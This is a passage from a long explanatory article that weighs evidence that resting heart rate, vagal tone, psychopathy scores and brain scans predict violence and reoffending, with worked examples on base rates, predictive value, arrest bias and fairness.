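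The researchers divided the men into five groups by heart rate, from at most 60 beats per minute in the slowest group to at least 83 in the fastest. The table shows the hazard ratio for a violent conviction in the slowest group relative to the fastest, as the researchers adjusted for more and more differences between the men.

| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Year of birth and of conscription | 1.24 (1.20–1.28) |
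| Also height, weight, body mass index and diastolic blood pressure | 1.28 (1.23–1.32) |
| Also IQ, psychiatric disorders and childhood social class | 1.39 (1.35–1.44) |
| Also physical fitness (572,610 men) | 1.49 (1.44–1.55) |

The ratio rises after adjustment because the men with low resting heart rates had other small advantages. Fewer of them came from working-class families (37.5 percent, against 41.5 percent in the group with the fastest heart rates), fewer had a psychiatric disorder, and they did better on an exercise bike. These advantages are associated with less crime, so without adjustment they hide part of the link between low heart rate and crime.

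In the last row, adjusting for fitness increased the ratio. It should have shrunk if the link existed only because fit young men have slower hearts and get into more fights.

Excluding men who already had convictions at 18 did not change the results. The register lacks heart rates for about half of the conscripts, largely because it has almost none for 1984 to 1993. Men without a recorded heart rate did not differ systematically from the others. Blood pressure, recorded for 1.2 million men, gave a similar result. Men in the lowest fifth for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had a 38 percent higher hazard of violent crime than men in the highest fifth.

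The link was stronger for violent crimes that led to a custodial sentence (1.67) than for less serious ones (1.42). It also appeared for drug, property and traffic crimes. Heart rate had no clear link with sexual crimes among men who had committed no other violence (1.06, interval 0.87 to 1.30), so it would probably not help officials decide whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences. Men with a low resting heart rate were also 39 percent more likely to be assaulted and 39 percent more likely to be injured in accidents, so a low heart rate seems to indicate something broader than a tendency toward violence.

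### From a hazard ratio to individual men

A hazard ratio of 1.39 sounds like something a court could use, so it's worth converting it into numbers of men. In the fastest group, there were about 27 first violent convictions for every 10,000 years of follow-up. At that rate, about 48 of every 1,000 men would have a violent conviction after 18 years. If the hazard for slow-hearted men is 1.39 times as high, their share is

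1 − (1 − 0.048)^1.39 ≈ 0.066

or 66 of every 1,000. The other 934 would have no violent conviction.

If the army had flagged every man in the slowest group as a risk, it would have flagged 18.7 percent of the men and 19.0 percent of those later convicted of violence, which is barely better than choosing men at random. This comparison slightly understates how well heart rate predicts violence, because the researchers followed men with slow heart rates for about two years less on average than men with fast ones. After adjusting for that difference, sorting men into the five groups gives an AUC of about 0.52, by a rough calculation from the published counts.

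Latvala made the same point to reporters, stressing that "the vast majority" of men with low resting heart rates do not commit crimes, according to CBS News' *Low resting heart rate tied to criminal behavior in men*. About 80 percent of the men in his study's lowest heart rate group had no conviction after the assessment for any of the crimes he counted, violent or nonviolent.

The estimate of 1.39 is nevertheless very precise. With data on 700,000 men, researchers can be almost certain that a difference exists even when it is much too small to tell one man from another.

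### Men who already have convictions

A parole board deals only with people who have already offended, so it would want to know whether heart rate predicts another conviction. In *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending*, Oskarsson, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2021) used Swedish registers to follow 407,533 men with at least one conviction. Courts later convicted 47 percent of them of another crime and 6.2 percent of a violent crime.

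Heart rates were available for 230,141 of the men. After all adjustments, the slowest fifth had a hazard ratio of 1.17 for any reoffending and 1.23 for violent reoffending, relative to the fastest fifth. Without adjustment, the ratios were 1.06 and 1.12. Adjusting for birth year, age at first conviction and childhood social class barely changed them, and most of the increase came when the researchers added height, weight and fitness. A parole board would therefore also need to test a man's fitness to get the full predictive value of his heart rate.

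Blood pressure did better as a raw measure. The lowest fifth had an unadjusted ratio of 1.25 for any reoffending, which fell to 1.19 after adjustment. (The study's abstract describes this group as having a systolic pressure of 80 or less, which would be dangerously low, but the table gives the range as 80 to 119.)

Oskarsson and colleagues say that the two measures contribute uniquely to the prediction of reoffending and might belong in risk assessment tools. They acknowledge that the measures may have limited importance on their own, but hope they could add to the established predictors. The study doesn't show either claim, because it did not adjust for the number of earlier convictions, drug use or psychiatric disorders, and the researchers did not test whether adding heart rate to an existing tool would make its forecasts more accurate. With ratios this close to 1, any gain would probably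 be tiny.

### Women, and cohorts outside Sweden

Military service was voluntary for Swedish women, so the women who attended the assessment were an unusual group, with wealthier families and fewer convictions than other women. Oskarsson, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending*, studied 12,499 of them and found that the fifth with the lowest resting heart rates had a hazard ratio of 1.35 for any conviction (interval 1.04 to 1.76). That is close to the figure for men, but the evidence is much weaker. A test of whether the five heart-rate groups differed gave p = 0.12, and only 84 women had a violent conviction, too few to draw conclusions about violence.

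Another problem is that the researchers counted convictions from age 15, although the women were almost 19 on average when staff measured their heart rates. More than half of the women with convictions had their first one before the measurement. When the researchers counted only later convictions, the estimates were similar but no longer statistically significant. For women, the study is therefore closer to a comparison of known offenders with others than to a prediction of later offending.

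*Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence* (Murray, Hallal and colleagues, 2016) followed children born in 1993 in Pelotas, a city in southern Brazil. The researchers measured heart rate at ages 11, 15 and 18, and combined confidential questionnaires with police and court records for 3,618 participants. Violence was much more common than in the Swedish data, partly because the definition included carrying a weapon and participants reported crimes that the police never heard about. By this definition, 27 percent of the young men and 11 percent of the young women had committed a violent crime.

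Of the boys whose heart rates at 15 were in the slowest quarter of the cohort, 34 percent had committed a violent crime by 18, compared with 20 percent of those in the fastest quarter. This is the largest gap in any of these cohorts. Even so, about two-thirds of the boys in the slowest quarter had not committed a violent crime, and a rough reconstruction from the published odds ratios gives an AUC of about 0.56. For girls, heart rate at 11 or 15 did not clearly predict violence. A slow heart rate at 18 was associated with violence in girls, but the researchers measured both at the same age, so this result doesn't show that heart rate predicts later violence.

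Older British data are consistent with the results for men. Jennings, Piquero and Farrington (2013), in *Does Resting Heart Rate at Age 18 Distinguish General and Violent Offending*, used criminal records up to age 50 for 411 men from South London. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, men with low resting heart rates at 18 had more convictions, including violent ones. The count began at age 10, so it included some convictions from before heart rate was measured.

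### Pooled results and exceptions

Raine, Brodrick and colleagues (2024), in *Increased cardiac vagal tone in childhood-only, adolescent-only, and persistently antisocial teenagers*, count five meta-analyses that found lower resting heart rates in antisocial people. The average gap has shrunk over time, from 0.44 standard deviations in Ortiz and Raine's (2004) analysis of studies of children and adolescents to 0.20 in Portnoy and Farrington's (2015) and 0.17 in de Looff and colleagues' (2022), although the three covered different ages and behaviors. With a gap of 0.17, a random antisocial person would have a lower resting heart rate than a random comparison person about 55 times in 100. Portnoy and Farrington found a larger gap of 0.35 for violence, but this estimate relied on two British cohorts and an American study of 40 men.

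Not all analyses found a significant link. A meta-analysis by Fanti and colleagues pooled five studies comparing children with and without conduct disorder and found no significant difference in resting heart rate. *Physical and mental health in adolescence*, which used Fitbit data from the American cohort that also provided brain scans for the studies of conduct problems, reports no significant link between resting heart rate and externalizing symptoms such as aggression and rule-breaking (p = 0.08 in about 4,500 children). Raine and colleagues treat the link as established in women because of the Swedish conscript study, but its results are not strong enough to support that conclusion.

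### Why would a slow heart go with crime?

Two theories dominate the literature on the link between low resting heart rate and antisocial behavior. According to the *fearlessness* theory, a medical examination is mildly stressful, so a low heart rate during one suggests that the person isn't nervous and may also be less afraid of punishment. According to the *stimulation-seeking* theory, low arousal feels unpleasant, and people try to escape it by doing exciting things, including breaking the law. Both theories predict more accidents among people with low resting heart rates, so Latvala and colleagues could not tell which was right.

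Hammerton, Heron and colleagues (2018), in *Low resting heart rate, sensation seeking and the course of antisocial behaviour*, tested the second theory more directly with 4,046 young people from ALSPAC, a British birth cohort. Researchers measured their heart rates at about age 12 and their taste for intense experiences at about 14. Between 15 and 21, they reported which of eight kinds of antisocial act, such as shoplifting, assault or carrying a weapon, they had committed in the past year.

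Participants whose heart rate was ten beats per minute slower reported 0.08 more kinds of antisocial act at age 15, or eight more per 100 people. Sensation seeking accounted for 0.06 of the 0.08. Their mothers' ratings of callous and unemotional traits were unrelated to heart rate. These results favor stimulation seeking as the explanation, but Hammerton and colleagues did not measure fearlessness, which they note probably overlaps with sensation seeking.

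The effect nearly vanished after adjustment for sex, body size, smoking, drinking and parents' crimes. The path through sensation seeking shrank from 0.06 to 0.01, mainly because boys have lower resting heart rates than girls and commit more antisocial acts. Forecasters already know a person's sex, so the part of the effect that reflects sex adds little to a prediction. Heart rate also had little effect on how quickly antisocial behavior declined after age 15, so it wouldn't help much in identifying the teenagers who will grow out of it.

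Raine and colleagues tested the fearlessness theory in a different way, using data from the Pittsburgh study of boys that also supplied the men for the amygdala research. The researchers recorded the heart rates of 284 boys, who were teenagers by then, while the boys rested, watched for a number on a screen, and prepared to describe the worst thing that had ever happened to them. If slow hearts reflect a lack of fear, the difference in heart rate between antisocial boys and others should have been largest in the third condition, but it was about the same in all three.

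The test may not have been very frightening, though. Average heart rates rose by only three to five beats per minute, and the differences between the three conditions were not significant after adjustment. An earlier study of 68 delinquent boys, which Oskarsson and colleagues describe, gives the theory some support, although the sample is too small to be conclusive. Resting heart rate did not predict reoffending, but boys whose heart rates reacted less to a stressful task were more likely to reoffend over the next five years.

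A fast resting heart rate may be as informative as a slow one. In the unadjusted figures for reoffending, all four of the slower groups had hazard ratios between 1.05 and 1.07, so only the fastest group stood out. People with fast resting heart rates are more prone to anxiety and depression, and perhaps anxious men are more careful to stay out of trouble, which would fit a theory based on fear. This explanation is only a possibility, because the adjusted figures show a more gradual decline from the slowest group to the fastest.

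Family background may explain much of the link between a low resting heart rate and crime. Kendler and colleagues compared relatives among 369,301 Swedish men in *The causal nature of the association between resting pulse in late adolescence* (2020). If a slow heart itself led to crime, the brother with the slower heart should be more likely to offend, by about as much as in a comparison of two unrelated men. According to Oskarsson and colleagues, Kendler's group concluded that the link came largely from genes and surroundings that relatives share, which affect both pulse and crime. Heart rate can still help predict crime without causing it, but a criminal record in a man's father or brothers may provide some of the same information.

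The cohorts rule out fitness as an explanation and support stimulation seeking slightly more than fearlessness, but they don't show that either is the main explanation. Sex differences in blood pressure are hard to reconcile with any account based only on low arousal, because women have lower blood pressure than men but commit far fewer crimes.

### Fear conditioning

Resting heart rate is at best an indirect sign of fear. Fear conditioning tests measure how well a person learns to fear something. In a typical test, the person hears two tones, one of which is always or usually followed by a loud, unpleasant noise. Electrodes on the hand measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating. After a few repetitions, most people sweat slightly at the tone paired with the noise, before the noise arrives, and react less to the other tone. The difference between the two responses shows how strongly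 they have learned to expect the noise.

The theory linking fear conditioning to crime is that children learn to behave in much the same way. A child punished for stealing should come to feel uneasy at the thought of stealing again, but punishment won't leave much unease in a child who conditions poorly. Oskarsson and colleagues suggest that low arousal could contribute to crime in this way, because a person who feels little fear would be harder to condition. Some indirect evidence comes from treatment studies, where children with disruptive behavior disorders who also have low resting heart rates seem to benefit less from behavioral therapy.

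Latvala and colleagues cite two studies, one of adolescent boys with conduct disorder and one of juvenile offenders, as support for the fearlessness theory. They summarize the results as weaker fear conditioning, measured by skin conductance, and weaker startle blinks in response to unpleasant stimuli.

These studies tested young people who were already in trouble, so, like the brain comparisons, they can't show which came first. Years of punishment or violence at home might have dulled their response to an unpleasant noise. A weak response might also reflect inattention, since someone who doesn't notice which tone comes before the noise can't learn to fear it. To show that poor conditioning comes first, researchers would have to test children well before any of them could have a criminal record and follow them into adulthood. To show that it helps forecast offending, they would also have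 to compare it with early behavior problems, which parents and teachers can report without lab tests.

### Vagal tone

The vagus nerve, part of the parasympathetic branch, slows the heart. Its activity, known as *vagal tone*, can't be read directly from a pulse, so researchers estimate it from how much the heart speeds up when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. A larger difference indicates higher vagal tone. High vagal tone could explain why antisocial people tend to have low resting heart rates.

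In the Pittsburgh data, Raine and colleagues found higher vagal tone in boys who had been antisocial only as children, only as adolescents, or throughout. The differences ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 standard deviations. Heart rate accounted for about 47 percent of the relation between vagal tone and antisocial behavior. But the three antisocial groups did not differ detectably from each other in either measure, and boys who had stopped being antisocial years earlier still had low heart rates and high vagal tone. Even if these are lasting traits, a forecaster could not have used them to predict which antisocial boys would continue.

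Other studies found the opposite or no relationship. In *Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia Activity Predicts Internalizing and Externalizing Behaviors in Non-referred Boys*, lower vagal tone at rest predicted more behavior problems a year later, and only in boys. *Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia Moderates the Relation between Parent-Adolescent Relationship Quality* lists negative, null and positive results from earlier studies of ordinary young people. In *Rethinking Resting Heart Rate Variability*, Sinichi, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that variation in the time between heartbeats at rest is related to self-control or mental health problems among adolescents in Colombia, Nepal and South Africa.

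Raine and colleagues make a good argument against the low-vagal-tone theory. Less vagal activity should make the heart beat faster, but antisocial people tend to have lower resting heart rates. Raine and colleagues suspect that both high and low vagal tone can be associated with antisocial behavior, depending on the population. They may be right, but a court could then interpret the same vagal tone reading as a sign of either higher or lower risk.

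The direction also matters for treatment. Stimulating a branch of the vagus nerve through the skin of the outer ear raises vagal tone, and some researchers have proposed it for children with disruptive behavior disorders. If these children already have high vagal tone, as the Pittsburgh boys did, the treatment could make their behavior worse.

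## What the accuracy figures mean for one person

A parole board that receives a positive test result needs to know how likely this man is to reoffend. The board can't work that out from an AUC or an accuracy figure alone, because the probability also depends on the base rate, the share of people like him who reoffend. The same test can be right about most of the people it flags for a common outcome, such as rearrest for any crime, and wrong about nearly all of those it flags for a rare one.

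### How often a warning is right

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of future reoffenders whom it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other people whom it correctly clears. Suppose both are 75 percent, and a prison tests 1,000 people, 400 of whom will reoffend. The test flags 300 of those 400. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the other 600, which is 150 people. Of the 450 flagged people, 300 will reoffend, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV) is 67 percent. In general:

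*PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))*

The table applies the same test to 1,000 people at three base rates. The half-people are averages over many such groups.

| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| 5% | 37.5 | 237.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 247.5 | 3% |

The test is 75 percent accurate in every row, but the PPV falls with the base rate because the test wrongly flags a quarter of the people who won't reoffend, and there are more of them when reoffending is rarer. With these figures, a positive result triples the odds of reoffending (0.75 divided by 0.25) whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 5 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, which is about a 14 percent chance of reoffending.

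A board could use a stricter cutoff and flag only the 50 highest scorers out of 1,000 people. If scores are normally distributed, a test like this has an AUC of about 0.83, and at a base rate of 5 percent, about 16 of the 50 people flagged would reoffend. This raises the PPV from 14 to about 32 percent, but the board would miss about 34 of the 50 people who reoffend.

The example is about as accurate as the best published result for brain measures. The model that Steele and colleagues fitted to 41 men had a sensitivity of 83 percent and a specificity of 71 percent, so a positive result multiplied the odds of rearrest by about 2.9. Those figures are probably too high, for the reasons given earlier, and they concern rearrest for any crime. Even if the model predicted violent crime equally well, only about 23 percent of its positive results would be correct in the 2013 sample, where police rearrested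 nine of 96 men for violence.

### Common outcomes and rare ones

*Clarifying the relationship between mental illness and recidivism using machine learning* (Cohen, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that 44 percent of people released from American state and federal prisons reoffended within a year, and more than 80 percent within ten years. Violent reoffending is usually much less common, but its rate varies widely between groups. One of the highest rates comes from *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* (Allen, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2024), a study of 254 young men over the five years after they left a high-risk juvenile facility in New Mexico.

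The last column of the table shows how often a warning would be right if each outcome had a test with 75 percent sensitivity and specificity.

| Group | Outcome | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men from the juvenile facility, 5 years | Felony rearrest | 65% | 85% |
| The same young men | Violent felony rearrest | 43% | 69% |
| Swedish men with an earlier conviction | Any new conviction | 47% | 73% |
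| The same Swedish men | Violent conviction | 6.2% | 17% |
| New Mexico women after prison, almost 7 years | Violent felony rearrest | 12% | 28% |
| New Mexico men in the 2013 study, about 3 years | Violent rearrest | 9.4% | 24% |
| Swedish conscripts, 18 years | Violent conviction | 5.6% | 15% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because arrests are more common than convictions and the follow-up periods differ, but they show why a PPV from one setting doesn't apply in another. A warning that would be right about two-thirds of the time for the young men would be right about a sixth of the time for the Swedish offenders. Homicide must be rarer than any of the violent outcomes in the table, because it is only one kind of violent crime.

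Researchers can also create a misleading base rate by choosing whom to study. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed two studies of extremism with a total of 2,328 participants, of whom 1,420 (61 percent) were violent extremists. That share is much higher than in any population the police deal with, so a PPV calculated directly from those participants would be far too high.

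### How accurate the existing methods are

A brain measure has to compete with tools that are themselves only moderately accurate. Haveman and colleagues put the accuracy of current risk assessment tools at 65 to 75 percent. Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed 38 studies containing 40 newer models, which used complex machine learning, such as random forests and neural networks, to predict violence. Five of the models had AUCs below 0.70, 16 were between 0.70 and 0.80, three were between 0.80 and 0.90, and five were above 0.90.

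The very high figures are suspect. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each candidate predictor, although the guideline for complex methods is at least 20. With so few cases, a model can easily fit chance patterns. Only three studies tested a model on people from another place or period, and the reviewers rated 31 of the 38 as having a high risk of bias. In six studies, some of the information used to predict violence may also have been used to define it.

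Only eight of the studies reported *calibration*, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people a 30 percent risk, about 30 of them will be violent. A model with a high AUC can still give everyone a risk twice as high as it should be, because the AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. For a board deciding about one man, calibration matters at least as much as ranking, and it can fail when a tool is used in a place with a different base rate.

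Tools may also do worse in daily use than in research. Neal and colleagues studied a set of questionnaires and ratings in the field, including measures of general violence risk, psychopathy and anger. None predicted better than chance whether a person would commit violence involving contact, commit or threaten such violence, or return to the hospital for any reason. The researchers suggest the timing of the assessments, the difference between controlled studies and field conditions, and base rates as possible reasons. A low base rate doesn't lower an AUC by itself, but it leaves few cases from which to estimate one, so a study can fail to show that a useful scale predicts better than chance.

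#### Psychopathy scores in high-risk young men

Allen and colleagues used the youth version of the psychopathy checklist, which is scored from 0 to 40 like the adult one. They also estimated the young men's IQs and counted the substances each had ever been dependent on. Within five years, police arrested 164 of the 254 for a felony and 108 for a violent felony.

Each additional point on the checklist raised the hazard of a violent felony arrest by about 6 percent, after adjustment for IQ and drug dependence. The standard deviation was about six points, so if a young man with an average score has a 43 percent chance of such an arrest, one who scores a standard deviation higher has roughly a 55 percent chance, and one who scores a standard deviation lower has roughly a 32 percent chance. The difference is worth knowing, but nearly half of the higher scorers would have no violent arrest, and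 about a third of the lower scorers would have one.

Almost all the predictive power came from factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial traits. Factor 1, which covers manipulation and lack of empathy, predicted violent felonies on its own (p = 0.010), but not once the model included factor 2, IQ and drug dependence. Factor 2 is also the part of the score that cortical structure did not predict in the study of 804 prisoners.

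The researchers did not compare the checklist with another tool, such as the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, so the study can't show whether an interviewer should prefer the checklist. They also fitted and assessed the model on the same 254 men.

#### What a diagnosis adds

Cohen and colleagues tested whether information about mental illness and substance use improves predictions based on a person's record and demographic details. They interviewed 394 people in three Midwestern prisons and recorded 28 diagnoses, 20 symptom counts and 16 measures of substance use. They compared models with and without this information, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times.

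The model predicted whether a person had been in prison before, and 31.7 percent had. Guessing "no" for everyone would therefore have been right 68.3 percent of the time. Criminal charges and demographic details had a 99.6 percent probability of improving on that guess. Adding both mental illness and substance use had only a 39 percent probability of improving accuracy further. The probability of improvement was 60 percent for adding mental illness to a model that already included substance use, and 53 percent for adding substance use to one that already included mental illness, both close to even odds.

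The study looked at earlier imprisonment, so it doesn't test whether future offending can be predicted. Using past imprisonment as the outcome also makes older age look like a risk factor, because older people have had more time to go to prison. Those with an earlier sentence averaged 37 years old, and the others 33. The results for substance use are hard to interpret because 86 percent of the sample had met the criteria for a substance use disorder, leaving little variation. The sample excluded people with psychosis or bipolar disorder, so the results don't apply to the patients in forensic hospitals.

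Still, the comparison is fairer than most in the brain literature. Dozens of detailed clinical measures, several of them plausibly related to crime, did not reliably improve predictions based on easily obtained information. There is no obvious reason to expect a brain scan to do better on the same test.

### How to test what a scan adds

A proper test uses the same people in both models. If 96 men have scans but only 86 have complete psychopathy ratings, both models must use those 86, or the comparison will partly reflect which men were left out.

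The model without the scan should be as strong as easily obtained information allows, so it should include age, the number and type of earlier convictions, time already spent in prison, and the score on whichever tool the board already uses. Several brain studies left out the number of earlier offenses or recorded only whether there were any.

Researchers should then set every part of both models, including the weight of each predictor and the cutoff for calling someone high-risk, before applying them to new people, preferably from a different prison or a later period. Allen's tests on later New Mexico prisoners did not meet this standard because he re-estimated the weights.

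Haveman and colleagues describe one study in which accuracy was 68 to 75 percent and came mostly from earlier convictions, long-term cannabis use and reactive aggression. It rose to 72 to 80 percent when the researchers added biological measures. To judge whether that gain of about four or five points is useful, a board would want to know how many people the added measures moved across the cutoff, and how many of those moves were mistakes.

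### What an AUC gain of 0.01 would change

In the New Mexico women, ACC activity raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. Suppose a scan raises an AUC from 0.70 to 0.71 in new people, and a board flags the 400 riskiest of every 1,000 people in a group with a base rate of 40 percent. If the scores are normally distributed and the scan's information doesn't overlap with that of the other predictors, the results are roughly as follows.

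| Per 1,000 people | Without the scan | With the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 228 | 232 |
| Flagged but won't reoffend | 172 | 168 |

The board would catch four more reoffenders and wrongly flag four fewer people. The scans would change its decisions about 93 people, correcting about 50 mistakes and introducing about 43 new ones. The net gain would be about seven correct decisions for every 1,000 scans.

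For a rare outcome, the gain is even smaller. If the base rate is 5 percent and the board flags 50 people in every 1,000, the scan would help it find about one more true case for every 2,000 people scanned.

These figures assume that the gain is real, but a marker this weak is hard to detect. By a standard power calculation, a study would need about 520 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at a base rate of 40 percent, and about 2,600 at a base rate of 5 percent. No brain-scan study of rearrest has come close to 2,600 people.

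A small gain in accuracy can be worthwhile when the measure is free and mistakes do little harm. Adding a date of birth to a form costs nothing, so even a gain of 0.01 would justify it. An MRI scan requires a machine, trained staff and a willing prisoner who can lie still, and the money spent on it might instead pay for a better interview or a more complete check of court records.

### What neuroprediction still had to show in 2018

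In *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2018), Poldrack, Monahan and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists, legal scholars and a statistician, reviewed this field. They concluded that the usefulness of neuroscience for assessing the risk of violence had not yet been established, and they recommended practices to make such assessments more valid and reliable. They used "prediction" strictly to mean accuracy in new samples. Any medical test would have to meet most of these standards, and research since 2018 has met few of them.

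The most progress has been in testing findings on new samples, but the results have mostly gone against the ACC as a marker. The effect disappeared in two later groups of men and reversed in women. The blood-flow result from the 44 Swedish patients still needs testing in a new sample.

The reliability of individual prisoners' scores on the go/no-go task is still unknown, and this is the easiest of the gaps to close.

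Brain studies have mostly predicted crime in general, although the title of the 2018 paper refers to violent behavior. The 2013 study, the Swedish study and the later study of New Mexico women all recorded too few violent outcomes to model separately. The young men from the juvenile facility would be better for studying violence, since 108 of them had a violent felony arrest within five years. Kiehl's group recruited them as part of a neuroimaging project, but the 2024 paper reports only their psychopathy scores and other conventional measures.

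*Usefulness beyond existing tools.* Delfin and colleagues compared blood flow with ordinary risk factors, and Kiehl's group has regularly included age and psychopathy. Neither approach is the same as adding a scan to a standard tool's score and applying both to new people. Kozhevnikova and colleagues left models based only on brain or genetic data out of their 2026 review to focus on models that clinics might use.

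### When the label is an arrest

The calculations above all treat the outcome as a fact about the person, but an arrest also depends on where the police patrol, whom they stop, and whether anyone reports the crime. A model trained to predict arrests may therefore partly predict who gets police attention.

Imagine two neighborhoods, each with 1,000 men recently released from prison, 400 of whom commit a crime within three years. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 60 percent of the offenders there, but only 30 percent in the second. The records then show 240 arrested men in the first and 120 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate men in the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although men in both reoffend at the same rate. New records from the same neighborhoods would have the same bias, so testing the model on them would seem to confirm its forecasts.

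A brain measure could pick up this bias even if the model isn't given addresses. If poverty or poor sleep affects the brain and is more common in the heavily policed neighborhood, men there will have different scans on average, and the difference will predict arrest. Adjusting for neighborhood might help, but few brain studies record where participants live after release.

Among the people Cohen and colleagues studied, 42 of the 110 Black participants (38 percent) had been in prison before, compared with 74 of the 239 white participants (31 percent). This modest gap could be chance in a sample of this size, and the data can't show how much of it comes from conduct and how much from policing, prosecution or sentencing. The researchers note that police watch some minority neighborhoods more closely and stop and search Black and Hispanic men more often, and they suggest that this could matter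 more for recidivism than any personal trait. They couldn't test this because they had no information on policing or neighborhoods. But they included race among the demographic predictors, so their models could use any such racial difference directly.

Work also affects whether people reoffend. Reportedly, only 55 percent of people who leave prison have any earnings in the first year, and only 20 percent of those earn more than $15,000. A man who can't find work near his home may reoffend for reasons that have little to do with how his brain responds to errors.

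Arrests can also mislead because they depend on who gets caught. Allen and colleagues noted that young men with higher IQs had fewer felony arrests, which could be because they made better decisions and committed fewer crimes, or because they were harder to catch. Brain measures might also be related to getting caught. A man who barely registers his own mistakes might be no more inclined to steal than anyone else, but more likely to get caught. This may also explain why only "unsuccessful" psychopaths had less orbitofrontal gray matter.

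Among the 193 of the 254 young men who identified as Hispanic or Latino, each additional checklist point was associated with about a 9 percent higher hazard of a violent felony arrest. This is good evidence that the score isn't simply separating Hispanic from non-Hispanic youths. But using arrests as the label is still a problem. Hispanic youths in the United States are more likely than white youths to be held in juvenile facilities, and the checklist draws on criminal records. If police arrest a boy often because of where he lives, those arrests can raise both his score and his later rearrest count.

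Different rearrest rates also lead to different error rates, even when warnings are equally accurate in each group. Suppose 50 percent of one group of 1,000 people and 30 percent of another are rearrested. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 percent of its warnings are correct. It then wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who are not rearrested in the first group (40 percent), and 120 of the 700 in the second (17 percent).

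| | Group with a 50% rate | Group with a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 of 500 | 180 of 300 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A person who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a false warning if he belongs to the first group. When the base rates differ, no adjustment can equalize all three rates (the hit rate, the share of correct warnings and the false alarm rate) unless the tool makes no mistakes. If the base rates differ only because of policing, the unfairness of the arrests carries over to the people the tool scores. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some American courts use, was largely about this conflict between measures. In-Mind's *Minority report* discusses race and biased training data in connection with the tool.

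Neuroscientists have often avoided the subject of race. The sociologist Oliver Rollins read the research on brain imaging and violence from the late 1980s to about 2012 and observed conferences on neuroscience, violence and law. Scientists told him they were "not looking too much into race", according to a passage from his book quoted in ASA SKAT's *Q&A with Oliver Rollins, author of Conviction* (2023). Rollins describes the result as a race-neutral logic. Leaving race out of an analysis doesn't make the arrest records neutral. Some later studies, including the one of 804 prisoners, adjust for race, but adjustment can't recover crimes that never led to an arrest.

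Researchers could reduce the problem by also asking people confidentially about their crimes, as the Brazilian cohort study did, or by collecting reports from victims and families. These sources have errors too, but different ones from police records. A brain measure that predicted both arrests and confidential reports would be less likely to be tracking police attention.

### Can a statistic about a group describe one man?

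Suppose a calibrated test puts a man in a group in which 60 percent reoffend. Some people think the group rate reveals little about him, since he will either reoffend or not. Others think 60 percent is the best available estimate of his risk and that a board should use it.

Much of the neuroscience literature is cautious about applying these figures to individuals. According to Discover, Aharoni and colleagues warned that their 2013 results supported only group tendencies, not individual predictions. *Imaging Violence in Schizophrenia* notes that every study it reviewed reported group differences, some based on only 10 to 15 violent patients. *Predicting Violent Behavior: Collectively vs. Individually*, a paper on the National Academies website, accepts that predictions about populations can help officials set policies but considers accurate predictions about individuals far more problematic.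 Predictions about populations also have a mixed record. The paper cites inconsistent results from predictive policing and a discouraging evaluation in Chicago, and quotes a RAND researcher who called the advantage over other good methods "incremental at best".

One argument for using group statistics is that a board has to decide anyway. If it ignores the 60 percent figure, it will rely on an impression of the man, which is also a generalization from other people, but with no record of how often it is right. *Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments* compares actuarial risk assessment with insurance, where companies use a fixed set of variables to estimate a probability. An insurer doesn't know which driver will crash, but its estimates are still much better than guesses. Gabrieli, Ghosh and Whitfield-Gabrieli (2015), in *Prediction as a Humanitarian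 and Pragmatic Contribution from Human Cognitive Neuroscience*, are also hopeful about prediction from brain measures. They distinguish the usual studies, which compare groups, from studies designed to forecast what happens to individuals, which a board would need.

The insurance comparison works for the probability but not for the consequences. An insurer can misjudge individual drivers and stay in business as long as its average is right. But if a board detains ten men who each have a 60 percent risk of reoffending, about four of them stay in prison for crimes they would not have committed, and the correct decisions about the other six don't help those four.

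A man's estimated risk also depends on which group he is compared with. A 66-year-old man with low ACC activity would fall in the half of the 2013 sample that had a 60 percent rearrest rate, if the result applies to him at all. His age group had a 13.4 percent rearrest rate over eight years in the Sentencing Commission's data. The 2013 study included nobody older than 52, so its data can't show which figure is closer to his risk. A good model combines such facts into one estimate, but the estimate is reliable only if researchers have studied enough men like him.

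*Brain-phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, 2023) reports that models predicting people's cognitive and behavioral traits from connections between brain regions, recorded while they do tasks, fail for people who don't fit the profile typical of the sample. The sample was deliberately varied and, at 194 people and growing, large for this type of work. If models of reoffending behave the same way, their mistakes would fall disproportionately on people whom a parole hearing most needs to recognize, such as a man with a long record and a difficult childhood who has in fact changed.

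Both sides could accept a calibrated probability for some purposes. If a treatment program has 100 places, using a tool that ranks people slightly better than chance will fill them with somewhat more suitable candidates, and nobody has to claim to know what any one person will do. Detention requires a much stronger claim about the individual, and a probability of 14 or even 67 percent leaves a lot of doubt. The dispute is still mostly theoretical for brain measures, because no one has yet produced a calibrated group figure that stays accurate in new people.

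## Brain and genetic evidence in criminal courts

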